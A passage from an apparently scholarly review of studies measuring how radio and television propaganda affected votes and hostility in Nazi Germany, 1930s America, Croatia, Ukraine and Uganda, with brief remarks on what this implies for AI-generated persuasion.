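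Radio signal strength offers less accidental variation in Germany than in Rwanda because much of Germany is flat, especially the north. On flat ground, reception depends almost entirely on distance from the transmitter, so little variation remains once a researcher controls for the free-space signal. As in Java, transmitters also stood near large cities, where the Nazis tended to do worse than in the countryside. A simple comparison of towns with good and poor reception could therefore suggest that radio reduced Nazi support even if nobody had listened to it.

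Adena and colleagues relied instead on changes over time. The network was expanding, so reception improved in some towns from one election to the next. In simplified form, they estimated

Nazi vote = β × radio + town effect + election effect + controls + error

The town effect controls for everything about a town that stayed the same, such as its religion or its distance from a city, and the election effect controls for national swings. The study also compares how much the Nazi vote grew from the previous election in places with and without radio. It does this for September 1930 and March 1933, the first elections after each change in radio content.

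This design fails if towns near transmitters were changing differently from other towns. That is a real possibility in early 1933, when the Nazis were arresting Communist leaders and violently attacking Social Democratic meetings. Both parties had much of their support in industrial cities. If the repression helped the Nazis more in those cities than elsewhere, the estimate of radio's effect in March 1933 would wrongly include some of that help.

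Several checks make such explanations less likely. Radio had no effect on outcomes measured before it carried political news. Adena and colleagues also tested how much their estimates changed as they added more controls. If known differences between towns barely affect the result, unknown ones would have to matter much more to account for it. The best evidence is still the reversal, because repression could explain why the Nazis gained more near transmitters in 1933 but not why they had gained less there in 1930.

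When the Nazis took over the radio, their propaganda replaced news that was hostile to them. Towns where that news had held down the Nazi vote had more voters who might now return to the party. Some of the party's gain in March 1933 may therefore reflect the end of the old broadcasts rather than the effect of the new ones.

### How many votes radio changed

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, 4.1 pp more than the 18.2% they received. The party's gain since 1928 would then have been 19.7 pp rather than 15.6 pp, so by this estimate anti-Nazi radio news prevented about a fifth of it. The Nazis would also have come close to the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%. Adena and colleagues suggest that this could have strengthened the Nazis' position in bargaining over policy and the choice of chancellor as early as 1930.

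If radio broadcasts had stopped in January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0% of the vote in March instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-percentage-point difference is about a quarter of their gain since the November 1932 election.

Radio's contribution of 2.9 pp may not have changed the course of events. The Nazis had a bare majority together with their allies in the German National People's Party, who won 8.0%. Without radio's contribution, the two parties would have had about 49%, unless some of those votes had gone to the allies instead. But the Enabling Act, the law of March 1933 that let Hitler's government rule by decree, needed a two-thirds majority. The Nazis would have needed the Catholic Centre Party's votes either way, and they were already using arrests and violence to get what they wanted.

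Radio also had the expected effects outside parliamentary elections. Pro-government broadcasts reduced support for the nationalists' referendum in 1929 and increased President Paul von Hindenburg's vote when Hitler stood against him in 1932.

### The persuasion rates

Adena and colleagues convert these effects into persuasion rates of 36.8% for the pro-government news of 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi propaganda of 1933, but they warn against comparing the two rates directly. Pro-government news had been on the air since 1929, while Nazi propaganda had been on the air for only five weeks. Nazi propaganda at the time also mainly targeted poor, uneducated workers, who were the least likely to own a radio. And by 1933 many of the Germans most open to the Nazi message already supported the party.

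The rates also have different denominators. Pro-government news could prevent Nazi votes only among people who would otherwise have voted Nazi, about 22% of voters in 1930. Nazi propaganda could win over anyone who was not already going to vote for the party, about 59% of voters in 1933. On the standard definition, 36.8% of the first group is about 8 votes per 100 listeners and 9.8% of the second is about 6, so the two campaigns had similar effects per listener.

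Both rates assume that four people listened to the radio for each subscription. If only two did, the rates would double to about 74% and 20%. If every voter in Germany listened, they would fall to about 18% and 5%. The 9.8% figure is therefore a rough guess within a range of perhaps 5 to 20%, and that range doesn't account for any error in the estimated effect on votes.

### Denunciations and letters under the dictatorship

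By the summer of 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, so later election results are weak evidence of what Germans thought. Adena and colleagues instead looked at what people did voluntarily.

Radio had no effect on Nazi party membership while its news was hostile to the party, but increased membership in 1933, after the Nazis took power. People join a ruling party to get jobs as well as out of conviction, so part of the increase may have come from radio convincing listeners that the Nazis would stay in power.

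Adena and colleagues also counted the Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942 and the antisemitic letters that the public sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. Most deportations before 1942 followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, whereas the state organised the later mass deportations. Towns with more exposure to Nazi radio had more deportations and sent more letters. Discrimination against Jews was less common in places with radio in 1928–1932, although that estimate is imprecise, and more common there in 1933–1934.

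Unlike votes, these outcomes involve harming particular people, which makes them closer to what RTLM tried to bring about. They are also harder to interpret, because a person might denounce a neighbour out of hatred, over a private quarrel, or to please the authorities.

### Where the propaganda backfired

The effect differed greatly between towns, which the average does not show. Adena and colleagues grouped the towns by prior attitudes, meaning what people believed or felt before the message reached them. No surveys had measured these attitudes, so the researchers used historical events as proxies.

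The oldest measure of local attitudes was whether a town had a pogrom during the Black Death of 1348–1350, when people in many German towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. Voigtländer and Voth report in *Hatred transformed* that towns with these pogroms remained more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s. The second measure was the 1924 vote for the NSFP, an extreme nationalist party. The third was inequality in land ownership in 1895, a proxy for popular discontent rather than antisemitism.

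Nazi radio increased denunciations and letters most where these measures of antisemitism were high. In towns that had a sizeable Jewish community but no history of antisemitism, it backfired, reducing both. The Jewish community matters because a town without Jews could not have had a pogrom, so the absence of one is no sign of tolerance. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who found the propaganda unbelievable came to think worse of the regime, and may then have resisted its other demands or even hidden Jews.

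The radio's effect varied in the same direction with three very different measures, which is reassuring. But the design provides no accidental variation in a town's history, so towns without a medieval pogrom may also have differed in trade, wealth or schooling, and any of these could have changed how people reacted to the radio. Evidence from one country also cannot show how often propaganda backfires elsewhere.

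If prior attitudes caused the backfire, this kind of effect might limit a chatbot less than it limits a radio station. A chatbot could give different arguments to people who hate a minority and people who live happily beside it, or avoid the subject with anyone likely to object.

### Does backfire rule out coordination?

The Rwandan data left open whether propaganda changes views or only coordinates behaviour, and Adena and colleagues use the backfire to address this question. They argue that if the radio had only signalled that nobody would punish attacks on Jews, it could have encouraged antisemites or had no effect, but it could not have reduced denunciations, even in a town full of people who disliked the message. At least part of the effect must therefore have come from the radio changing people's views, either towards its message or against it.

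The argument works against the idea that radio only granted permission. It works less well against coordination if that includes learning what other people will do. An antisemite in a tolerant town might listen to a speech in a bar and see the other customers react with disgust. His opinion of Jews would not change, but he would learn that informing on them would make him unpopular. In a town with many antisemites, the same speech would have encouraged him. Coordination on local opinion could therefore produce both the increase and the decrease.

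The deportation figures could also reflect emigration by Jews who heard the broadcasts, since the number deported from a town depended on how many still lived there. Jews in hostile towns already knew they were in danger, but in tolerant towns the radio may have been the clearest warning, and some Jews may have emigrated because of it. That would have reduced deportations from tolerant towns with good reception even if the broadcasts had no effect on how non-Jewish Germans behaved. Emigration is a weaker explanation for the letters to *Der Stürmer*, because people could write to complain about Jews even if none lived nearby.

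Even if the argument is right, it applies most directly to the tolerant towns. Denunciations increased in other towns, among people who may already have hated Jews and only needed to hear that the state approved. Adena and colleagues claim only that persuasion explains part of the overall effect, and they cannot tell from their data how large that part was.

### Hitler's speeches

Before 1933, the Nazis' main campaign tool was the mass rally. Many contemporaries thought Hitler's speeches were dangerously effective, and several German states banned him from speaking in public, including Bavaria from March 1925 to March 1927. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested that belief with data on 455 public appearances by Hitler between the end of the Bavarian ban and the election of March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting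 repeat visits.

Hitler tended to speak in populous places and, after he began to campaign by plane in 1932, in places near an airfield. Because the party didn't choose venues at random, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties was to get a visit. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how their votes changed from one election to the next. A county counted as visited if its main town lay within 10 km of a venue. To limit spillovers, they left out counties whose main town was 10 to 20 km away.

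Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within 1 pp of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. The estimate for July 1932, when the Nazis made their largest gain, was negative. Neither crowd size nor the number of speeches in a county made a systematic difference. The largest effect was on turnout in 1930, which the visits lowered by an estimated 2.4 pp relative to similar counties without a visit. This seems to have hurt the Communists and left the Nazi share of the electorate unchanged. Selb and Munzert link the drop in turnout to the violence that accompanied Nazi events, which may have kept opponents at home.

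The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances, up to five in a day, and his vote rose more in the places he visited. Speeches may work only when a campaign is intense, one-sided and just before a vote. But this is only one of five elections, and when Selb and Munzert looked only at speeches in the last few weeks before each election, the results were inconclusive. They judge that the effect in April 1932 was much too small to have won Hitler the presidency.

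Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party had begun to control the state and the media. But the contrast with radio may be smaller than it looks, because a county's result averages the effect on people who went to the rally with the result for everyone who didn't. Suppose a county had 100,000 eligible voters and an average crowd of 15,000, all of them local. If 59% of the crowd did not already support the Nazis, and the speech won over 9.8% of those, as the radio did in 1933, the party would gain about 870 votes, or 0.9 pp. That is no larger than many of the estimates that Selb and Munzert could not distinguish from zero. The gain from real crowds would have been smaller, since they included people from elsewhere and probably more supporters. Speeches may have been as persuasive as radio for those who heard them, but they reached far fewer undecided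 people.

The comparison also cannot detect any benefit that Hitler's speeches brought the party everywhere at once, for instance through newspaper reports or donations. Selb and Munzert think the effect through the press was small because most of the media were hostile and the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies. Their results still undermine the habit of inferring from the party's rise that Hitler's oratory must have caused it.

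### Growing up under the Nazis

A childhood in Nazi schools was a much longer exposure to propaganda than five weeks of radio or one evening at a rally. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for its effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, using answers from about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, which asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

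About 4% of all respondents met this definition. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everyone else (3.6%). Later generations are less antisemitic in general, so a fairer comparison leaves out everyone born from 1950 onwards. The gap is then 3.9 percentage points, which is still large for beliefs measured more than fifty years after the regime fell.

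People born in the 1920s spent longer under Nazi schooling, so they should show the effect as well. Their average views were more hostile, and more of the women were committed antisemites, but not more of the men. Voigtländer and Voth argue that this is because many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own combat force, and died in the war. In support, they show that in places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to be surveyed.

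This evidence has a different weakness from the radio studies. Every German child of that age went to a Nazi school, so there is no comparison group that grew up at the same time without Nazi schooling. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and often the loss of a father, and a comparison between birth decades can't separate the effects of these experiences from the effects of what they learned in class.

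Voigtländer and Voth attribute the greater antisemitism of the 1930s generation mainly to schools and youth organisations, partly by elimination. Radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head varied from town to town, but none predicted how much more antisemitic that generation was. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations. Both results could be right if the broadcasts mostly made adults feel free to act on what they already believed, which a survey sixty years later would not detect. Both could also be right if radio persuaded adults but added little for children who heard the same ideas at school every day. The survey recorded where people lived in 1996 or 2006, not where they grew up, so moves between towns may also have hidden some effect of local radio.

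Prior attitudes mattered for children, as they had for radio listeners. Voigtländer and Voth measured these attitudes by the vote share of antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that people born in the 1930s were 4.3 pp more likely than others to be committed antisemites in towns where these parties had won no votes or had not stood, and 8.3 pp more likely where the parties had won 10%.

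Unlike radio, Nazi schooling did not backfire on average, even where organised antisemitism had been weakest. One likely reason is that six-year-olds had few opinions of their own and had to listen at school, while adults in tolerant towns could turn the radio off or compare what they heard with their settled opinions and their experience of Jewish neighbours.

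## Hostile broadcasts in peacetime: the United States, Croatia and Ukraine

German voters in March 1933 heard only the Nazi side on the radio, while the new government was arresting its opponents. Researchers have also measured how broadcasts attacking a government or an ethnic group affected votes in three countries where people could vote as they liked and had plenty of other news. In the United States, a Catholic priest campaigned on the radio against President Franklin Roosevelt in 1936. Some Croatian villages can pick up Serbian public radio, and the election studied there took place twelve years after Croatia's war with Serbia ended. Some Ukrainian border towns could pick up Russian television. Ukraine was at peace when the broadcasts first reached them, but no longer at peace when they voted in 2014.

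Votes also help to separate persuasion from coordination, because ballots are secret. Voters have much less reason to fear or copy their neighbours than Rwandans had when deciding whether to join a militia. If a broadcast changes votes, it has probably changed what some people think.

The published persuasion rates are 28% for the priest and 3–4% for Serbian radio. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers defined listeners and voters.

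### Father Coughlin's campaign against Roosevelt

Father Charles Coughlin began broadcasting children's programmes in the 1920s and turned to politics when the Depression came. He bought airtime on stations across the country to attack bankers, communists and eventually Jews. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, puts his audience at 30 million people a week.

Coughlin was at first one of Roosevelt's loudest supporters. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts. In 1933, 66% of the mentions were favourable and none were hostile. In 1936, almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable. Coughlin had changed his 1933 slogan, "Roosevelt or ruin", to "Roosevelt and ruin", and told listeners to support William Lemke, the candidate of the new Union Party.

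Wang used the signal-strength design to compare 1,978 counties outside the South, where Roosevelt's vote share averaged 57%. Where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share was 2.4 pp lower. Almost all of those votes went to the Republican, Alf Landon, and hardly any to Lemke. The Democrats also lost 2.3 pp in that year's House elections.

Voters in counties with good reception may have had other reasons to dislike Roosevelt. Federal spending under his New Deal recovery programme varied from place to place, but controlling for it only reduces the estimate to 2.1 pp. Wang also compared neighbouring counties in the same state that would have received nearly the same signal on flat ground. In these pairs, a one-SD stronger signal reduced Roosevelt's vote share by between 1.0 and 2.1 pp, and the estimates were larger when actual reception differed more between the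 two counties. The effect was also larger in counties where more families owned a radio, as we would expect if people were listening.

The estimate drops to 1.4 percentage points when Wang includes the South, with a standard error of 0.87, and is not significant at the 5% level. There is a good reason to exclude Southern counties, because they voted overwhelmingly Democratic regardless of what was said on the radio. But the smaller estimate is the better one for the effect on the whole country.

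### How Wang arrived at 28%

Coughlin wanted people to stop doing something, so the people open to persuasion were those who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. The persuasion rate is then the effect of the signal on votes, divided by its effect on listening and by Roosevelt's share without the broadcasts:

f = (2.4/12.1) × (1/0.707) ≈ 28%

Wang reports a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 11% to 46%. This range allows for chance, but not for problems with the three inputs.

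The weakest input is the 12.1 pp effect on listening. It comes from an April 1938 opinion poll that asked people whether they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the November 1936 election, and some will have misremembered. The poll also recorded where people lived only by state, so Wang had to compare states with strong and weak average signals. That brings back the regional differences that the county comparison was designed to remove, although Wang controlled for several of them.

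A similar comparison for 1939 suggests that these controls were not enough. In states where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger, people were about 30 percentage points less likely to listen to news broadcasts regularly. One weekly speaker is very unlikely to have caused such a large difference, so the states probably differed in other ways. If so, the 12.1-point estimate and the persuasion rate based on it could be too high or too low.

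The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without Coughlin is also doubtful. Wang obtained it by predicting the vote if every county had had the weakest signal in the data. Roosevelt's actual share was 58.4%, so the estimate implies that Coughlin lowered it by 12 pp outside the South. If every 12.1 pp of listening lowered Roosevelt's share by 2.4 pp, a loss that large would require 62% of voters to have been regular listeners. Only about 30% of people in the poll said they were, which implies a loss of around 6 pp. Using this smaller loss raises the persuasion rate slightly, to 31%, but halves the number of votes that Coughlin changed in an election Roosevelt won easily.

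The effect on votes is the most reliable of the three inputs, but the comparisons between neighbouring counties gave smaller estimates of it, which would put the persuasion rate between 12% and 25%. The claim that Coughlin persuaded over a quarter of his listeners is possible, but closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle. It also applies only to listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt.

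### Catholics and trust in one man

Coughlin's effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. In the quarter of counties with the highest Catholic share, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 3.4 percentage points, and Wang calculates a persuasion rate of 38%. The poll on listening did not record religion, so the calculation assumes that a stronger signal added as many listeners in Catholic counties as elsewhere. Wang found no significant difference in this respect between more and less Catholic states, but this is a coarse check. If Catholics were more likely to tune in to a priest, the true persuasion rate among Catholic listeners was below 38%.

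How Catholic counties voted is more informative than the rate. Where the Catholic share was one SD (12 pp) above average, Coughlin's signal reduced Roosevelt's vote share by an extra 0.8 pp and raised Lemke's by an extra 0.9 pp, with no extra gain for Landon, the Republican. Elsewhere, voters whom Coughlin turned against Roosevelt mostly chose Landon, the obvious alternative. Voting for Lemke, who had no chance of winning, looks more like following Coughlin's advice. Another possible explanation is that many Catholics were lifelong Democrats who were unwilling to vote Republican.

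In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang gives several reasons for Coughlin's success. He had an extraordinary voice, which the novelist Wallace Stegner credited with "manly, heartwarming, confidential intimacy". He was a religious authority. Radio was new, and few speakers like him were on it. Ordinary Americans were desperate to understand the Depression, and he offered them simple explanations and remedies. These reasons are all plausible, but there was only one Coughlin, so we cannot tell from the data which of them mattered, though the larger effect in Catholic counties is some evidence that religious authority did. Wang also found smaller effects where more people could read, much as Yanagizawa-Drott did in Rwanda.

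### After Coughlin left the air

Coughlin lost his airtime after the National Association of Broadcasters turned against him in 1939, and the Catholic Church also distanced itself from him, but Wang finds that his effect on votes persisted. Places with more exposure to the broadcasts also bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. In later surveys, many people still linked the Democrats with communism and with getting the country into wars, as Coughlin had.

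This could have happened even if people forgot his arguments, because those who deserted the Democrats in 1936 may have got used to voting Republican and passed the habit on to their children. A permanent difference between counties, unrelated to the broadcasts, could also explain the lasting pattern. The comparison with 1932 makes that explanation unlikely, because the Democratic vote fell more from 1932 to 1936 where the signal was stronger. But some other change after 1932 could have affected the same counties.

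By the late 1930s Coughlin was openly antisemitic. His newspaper serialised the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery alleging a Jewish plot to rule the world, and he defended Nazism as a protection against communism. To test whether his broadcasts had any effect, Wang used FBI records to identify cities with a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 made a city about 12 percentage points more likely to have a branch in 1940.

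That is a very large effect, given that only 6% of the 736 cities had a Bund branch. It also depends on few cases, about 43 cities. As a placebo test, Wang looked at branches of an earlier pro-Nazi group, the Friends of New Germany, in 1934, before Coughlin became so antisemitic. The signal had no significant effect on them, but only about 14 cities had such a branch, so the test would probably have detected only a huge difference. The estimated effect on the Bund is still almost the same, at 10.5 pp, when Wang controls for those earlier branches.

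A branch of the Bund is also weak evidence of public opinion in a city, because a few dozen enthusiasts could found one. Broadcasts to millions can produce many small groups of extremists while leaving the average listener's views almost unchanged. Those groups may matter more for forecasting violence than the 2.4 pp effect on votes.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Coughlin meant to influence the people who heard him, whereas the Serbian radio that DellaVigna and colleagues studied was aimed at Serbs and could be heard by Croats only because they lived just across the border.

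From 1991 to 1995, Croatia fought for its independence against its Serbian minority, which Serbia supported militarily. The war killed about 20,000 people, most of them civilians, and drove about 250,000 from their homes. The Croatian region next to Serbia was under Serbian occupation for most of the war, and massacres and expulsions took place there. A decade later, Serbia's public broadcaster still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity. It gave 9% of its coverage to neighbouring countries, and most of that was about war and war crimes there. Croats can easily understand its broadcasts, since spoken Serbian and Croatian differ about as much as British and American English.

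For their main measure of reception, DellaVigna and colleagues drove to 139 villages in 2009 and 2010, stood by the church or the war memorial with an ordinary portable radio, and noted whether two people thought the stations were clear enough to listen to. In 16 villages they could hear at least one station. Reception by this measure was almost unrelated to the villages' other characteristics, including how badly the war had affected them. For a larger sample of 417 villages, they used signal strength predicted by a terrain model.

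Croats who listened to Serbian radio seem to have done so mostly for the music. Croatia restricts the public performance of some singers who were popular throughout the old Yugoslavia, and Serbian stations play them. In a street survey, people who listened to Serbian radio were more likely to know new songs by Serbian artists and to want those artists to give concerts in the region. Listeners to Croatian or Bosnian radio showed no such preference. Many villagers also leave the radio on all day, so they hear the news between the songs. The survey covered only 70 people in nine villages, but it suggests that entertainment can attract listeners who would never choose the politics, which counters the common argument that propaganda reaches only people who already agree with it.

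In Croatia's 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties won about 7% of the vote in the average village. Reception of Serbian radio raised this by 2.6 percentage points. The largest of these parties, the Croatian Party of Rights, wanted a "Great Croatia" for Croats only, including parts of modern Serbia. Most of its gains appear to have come from the moderate nationalists. There is some evidence that the Social Democrats, the major party friendliest to Serbs, also gained, which would mean that the radio polarized villagers rather than only moving them to the right.

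DellaVigna and colleagues also looked for graffiti hostile to Serbs, such as calls to hang them, and found some in 36 villages. They report that villages with reception were 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have it. With only 16 such villages, that is a difference of about six. Graffiti is a poor measure of how many people share a view, because one person can paint a whole village centre, but it does show that hostility was expressed in ways other than voting.

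### How solid the Croatian result is

The Hungarian radio placebo is reassuring, and adding more controls hardly changes the estimate. But the result is less secure when DellaVigna and colleagues control for the free-space signal, as Olken's method requires. The reception they measured by hand no longer has a significant effect. Predicted signal strength still does, though the estimate is less precise. With 16 villages on one side of the comparison, too little variation may remain.

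The results for other elections are mixed. Villages with reception also voted more for extreme nationalists in 2011, but in the main sample they did not in 2003. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest this is because some transmitters were still awaiting repair from the war and many refugees were voting from camps. If the transmitters were off the air, 2003 works as a placebo test and supports the study. But the researchers also say engineers had repaired most of them by the early 2000s, in which case the missing effect counts against it. Nobody seems to have records good enough to show which transmitters were working in 2003.

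In Croatia, the radio had less effect in villages where the war had disabled more people, or which had played a larger part in the fighting. Nationalism was already strong there, and people did not need a broadcast to remind them of the war. In Nazi Germany, by contrast, radio had the most effect on people whose attitudes already favoured the message. The pattern was different in Croatia perhaps because the radio provoked people rather than confirming what they thought.

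### Provocation by a message meant for someone else

DellaVigna and colleagues think Serbian radio was not trying to influence Croats. Most of its listeners were in Serbia, and a broadcaster that wanted a Croatian audience would have put its transmitters closer to the border. If so, the rise in Croatian nationalism was a side effect of the broadcasts rather than a failed attempt to win Croats over. The "persuasion rate" in this case is the share of listeners whom the broadcasts made angry or frightened enough to vote for the extreme right.

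In an October 2012 version of the paper, the researchers suggest three reasons for such a reaction. The broadcasts may have reminded Croats of the last war, made a new one seem more likely, or made them worry about what Serbs living in Croatia were hearing. Croats could have had this last worry without believing the broadcasts, if they thought other people did.

To test whether the content mattered, they ran an experiment in December 2010 with 80 ethnic Croat students at the University of Vukovar, a city that Serbian forces had occupied. Each student heard about 15 minutes of radio, made up of three news clips and two songs. The first two clips were Croatian and the same for everyone. The researchers varied the rest at random:

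| Group | Last news clip and songs |
|---|---|
| Croatian radio | Croatian news and popular Croatian songs |
| B92 | News from an independent Serbian station, neutral towards Croats, and popular Serbian songs |
| Public radio | News from Serbia's nationalist public broadcaster and Serbian songs, one about a paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia |

Afterwards, students who had heard either Serbian station felt colder towards Serbs and were less willing to work with one. The public station had a larger effect than B92. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that Croats were reacting mainly to Serbian nationalism, not just to being reminded that Serbs lived nearby.

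The experiment is only weak evidence for that conclusion. One of the songs may have produced most of the difference between the two stations, and a song about an alleged war criminal is more provocative than ordinary news. Each group sat in its own classroom, so anything unusual in one room would have affected everyone who heard the same recording. Students who had just heard a Serbian nationalist song could also guess the purpose of the questions about Serbs.

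The effect on party preferences also differed from the effect in the villages. The public station significantly raised students' opinion of the moderate nationalists, who had lost votes in villages with reception. It lowered their opinion of the Social Democrats, and its effect on the extreme nationalists was small and not significant. The researchers note that the students were younger, better educated and more nationalist than most Croats. The experiment's results were right about the direction of feeling but partly wrong about votes, which is a reason for caution about other experiments that measure opinions a few minutes after a message, including most of those on AI.

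The main lesson from Croatia for estimating risk is that a message can do harm that nobody intended. A threat model that starts with a hostile actor and a target would leave this case out. If AI makes it easy to produce nationalist content for one country's supporters, some of the damage may come from how people on the other side react when they see it.

### Russian television in Ukraine

Serbian radio had almost no Croatian sympathisers to persuade, but Russian television in Ukraine had both sympathetic and hostile viewers, often in the same town. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied the effect of these broadcasts on Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014. President Viktor Yanukovych had just abandoned office, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a separatist conflict with Russian backing was beginning in the east. Russian channels covered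 these events from the Russian government's point of view.

Analogue television from Russia reached across the border into Ukraine, but terrain blocked the signal in some towns and not in their neighbours. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared election results from polling precincts with and without reception, and surveyed residents about what they watched, what they thought and how they had voted. On average, Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties.

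That average combines opposite reactions. Peisakhin and Rozenas measured prior attitudes by support for pro-Russian candidates in earlier elections. People who already leaned towards Russia moved further in that direction, while those who leaned towards the West either did not change or turned against the pro-Russian side. The region near the border had long favoured pro-Russian candidates, so the shift towards the pro-Russian side outweighed the shift against it.

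The same broadcasts could therefore have had the opposite effect on the vote elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian television adds 10 pp to the pro-Russian vote among people who lean that way and subtracts 5 pp among everyone else. If 70% of voters lean towards Russia, the pro-Russian side gains 5.5 pp overall. If only 30% do, it loses 0.5 pp. Voters end up further apart in both places, but the propaganda would seem to have had almost no effect in the second if we looked only at the election result.

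Trust in Russian news varied widely across Ukraine. In a survey that openDemocracy reported, 30% of adults in Ukraine outside Crimea said they trusted Channel One, Russia's main state channel, compared with 62% in the eastern regions of Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv.

Unlike the Rwandan and German studies, this one has direct evidence on attitudes. The survey showed that Russian television changed what viewers thought, and Peisakhin and Rozenas conclude that it won votes mainly through persuasion rather than by getting existing supporters to the polls.

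How the effect varied with prior attitudes is less certain than the average effect. As in Germany, the variation could reflect other differences between the groups, here in language, religion or family ties. Past votes may also be an inaccurate measure of what people believed before they saw the broadcasts, because Russian channels could already have influenced those elections if they had been reaching the same towns for years.

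In an interview summarised in Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* (2015), Peisakhin drew on the results to argue that Ukraine and the West should not answer each Russian claim with slanted coverage, because this could drive pro-Russian viewers even further away. He preferred objective, factual journalism. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test the effect of replies to Russian broadcasts.

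### Why the persuasion rates are so far apart

The 3–4% figure for Serbian radio combines two calculations in the 2012 version of the paper by DellaVigna and colleagues, one using measured reception (4.3%) and the other using predicted signal strength (2.7%). Wang's list of earlier studies gives the same range for the article published in 2014. In an August 2013 revision, DellaVigna and colleagues raised their estimate of the effect on votes from 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points but still used 2.3 in the persuasion calculation. Using 2.6 raises the 4.3% to about 5%.

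This is still far below Coughlin's 28%, but the two rates have different denominators. Wang divided by the people who would have voted for Roosevelt. DellaVigna and colleagues divided by nearly everyone, including the 44% of Croats who did not vote. They also counted anybody who ever listened to Serbian radio, while Wang counted only regular listeners. It is possible to put the two on roughly the same footing:

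| | Coughlin | Serbian radio |
|---|---|---|
| Published persuasion rate | 28% | 3–4% |
| Votes changed per 100 voters who listened | 20 | 8 |
| The same, counting only weekly listeners to Serbian radio | 20 | 16 |

The second row divides each effect on votes by the matching effect on listening. The third uses the share of villagers who listened at least once a week, which was 32% with reception and 16% without. Those percentages represent about 12 and 5 people in the street survey, so the third row is very rough. It also assumes that occasional listeners were unaffected. Even so, counting similar people in both studies removes most of the sevenfold gap between their estimates.

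Any remaining difference could have several causes. Coughlin was a priest whom millions trusted, while Serbian radio came from a former enemy. Coughlin also told people how to vote, which the Serbian stations had no reason to do for Croats. Finally, American votes were easier to change, because a disappointed Roosevelt supporter could switch to the other main party, whereas a Croat had to choose a fringe party.

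A shortage of other news is a less convincing explanation. In 1939, 81% of Americans outside the South said they read a daily newspaper regularly and 63% listened to news broadcasts, so they had plenty of chances to hear Coughlin contradicted. Croatian villagers had Croatian radio, but few bought newspapers and many had no television.

Comparing two studies can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the audience, since both differ. The Ukrainian study comes closer because friendly and hostile viewers received the same channels from across the border, and Peisakhin and Rozenas measured the effect on both groups in the same way. The direction of the effect still differed between the two groups. A persuasion rate from one audience is therefore a poor guide to another, even when the speaker and message stay the same.

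## Broadcasts that called for defection, reconciliation or resistance

Most of the broadcasts described so far stirred up hostility towards a minority, a neighbouring country or a government. Radio has also carried appeals to rebels to go home, a soap opera meant to reconcile neighbours after a genocide, and coded instructions to resistance fighters. Economists and psychologists have measured the effects of these broadcasts, and their results help to show whether broadcasting can work as a defence against propaganda. They also give better evidence than studies of RTLM do on whether radio changes what people believe or only what they do.

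### Asking rebels to come home

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s, has caused an estimated 100,000 deaths. It filled its ranks by abducting children. Uganda offered LRA fighters an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to return, so two local stations began to broadcast appeals from parents and former fighters. One former fighter told those still in the bush, "There is nothing bad they do to people here."

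In 2008, Uganda and its neighbours attacked the LRA's camps, and the group scattered across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. After that, radio was the only way to reach potential defectors. The United Nations and an American charity, Invisible Children, helped build and expand small stations that broadcast instructions to fighters on where and how to surrender.

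Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, measured the effect of these messages from 2008 to 2015. They divided the region into squares about 14 km across and used the signal-strength design, but measured how much messaging each square received. For each station, they multiplied the share of the square it covered by its daily hours of defection messages, then added up the results for all stations. A square would score one hour if one station covered all of it with half an hour of messages a day and another covered half of it with an hour a day.

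Because the radio network was growing, the researchers could compare each square with itself over time, as Adena and colleagues did with German towns. This comparison would still be biased if stations had opened where the LRA was already in decline. The best evidence against that is that the same stations' news, religious and entertainment programmes, which served as a kind of placebo, had no effect on the conflict.

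A working-paper version, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018), gives these estimates:

| | One SD more messaging (about 20 minutes a day) | Over an hour a day, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −3% | −14.7% |
| People returning from the LRA | +1% | +6.0% |
| Looting | +1.6% | +9.7% |

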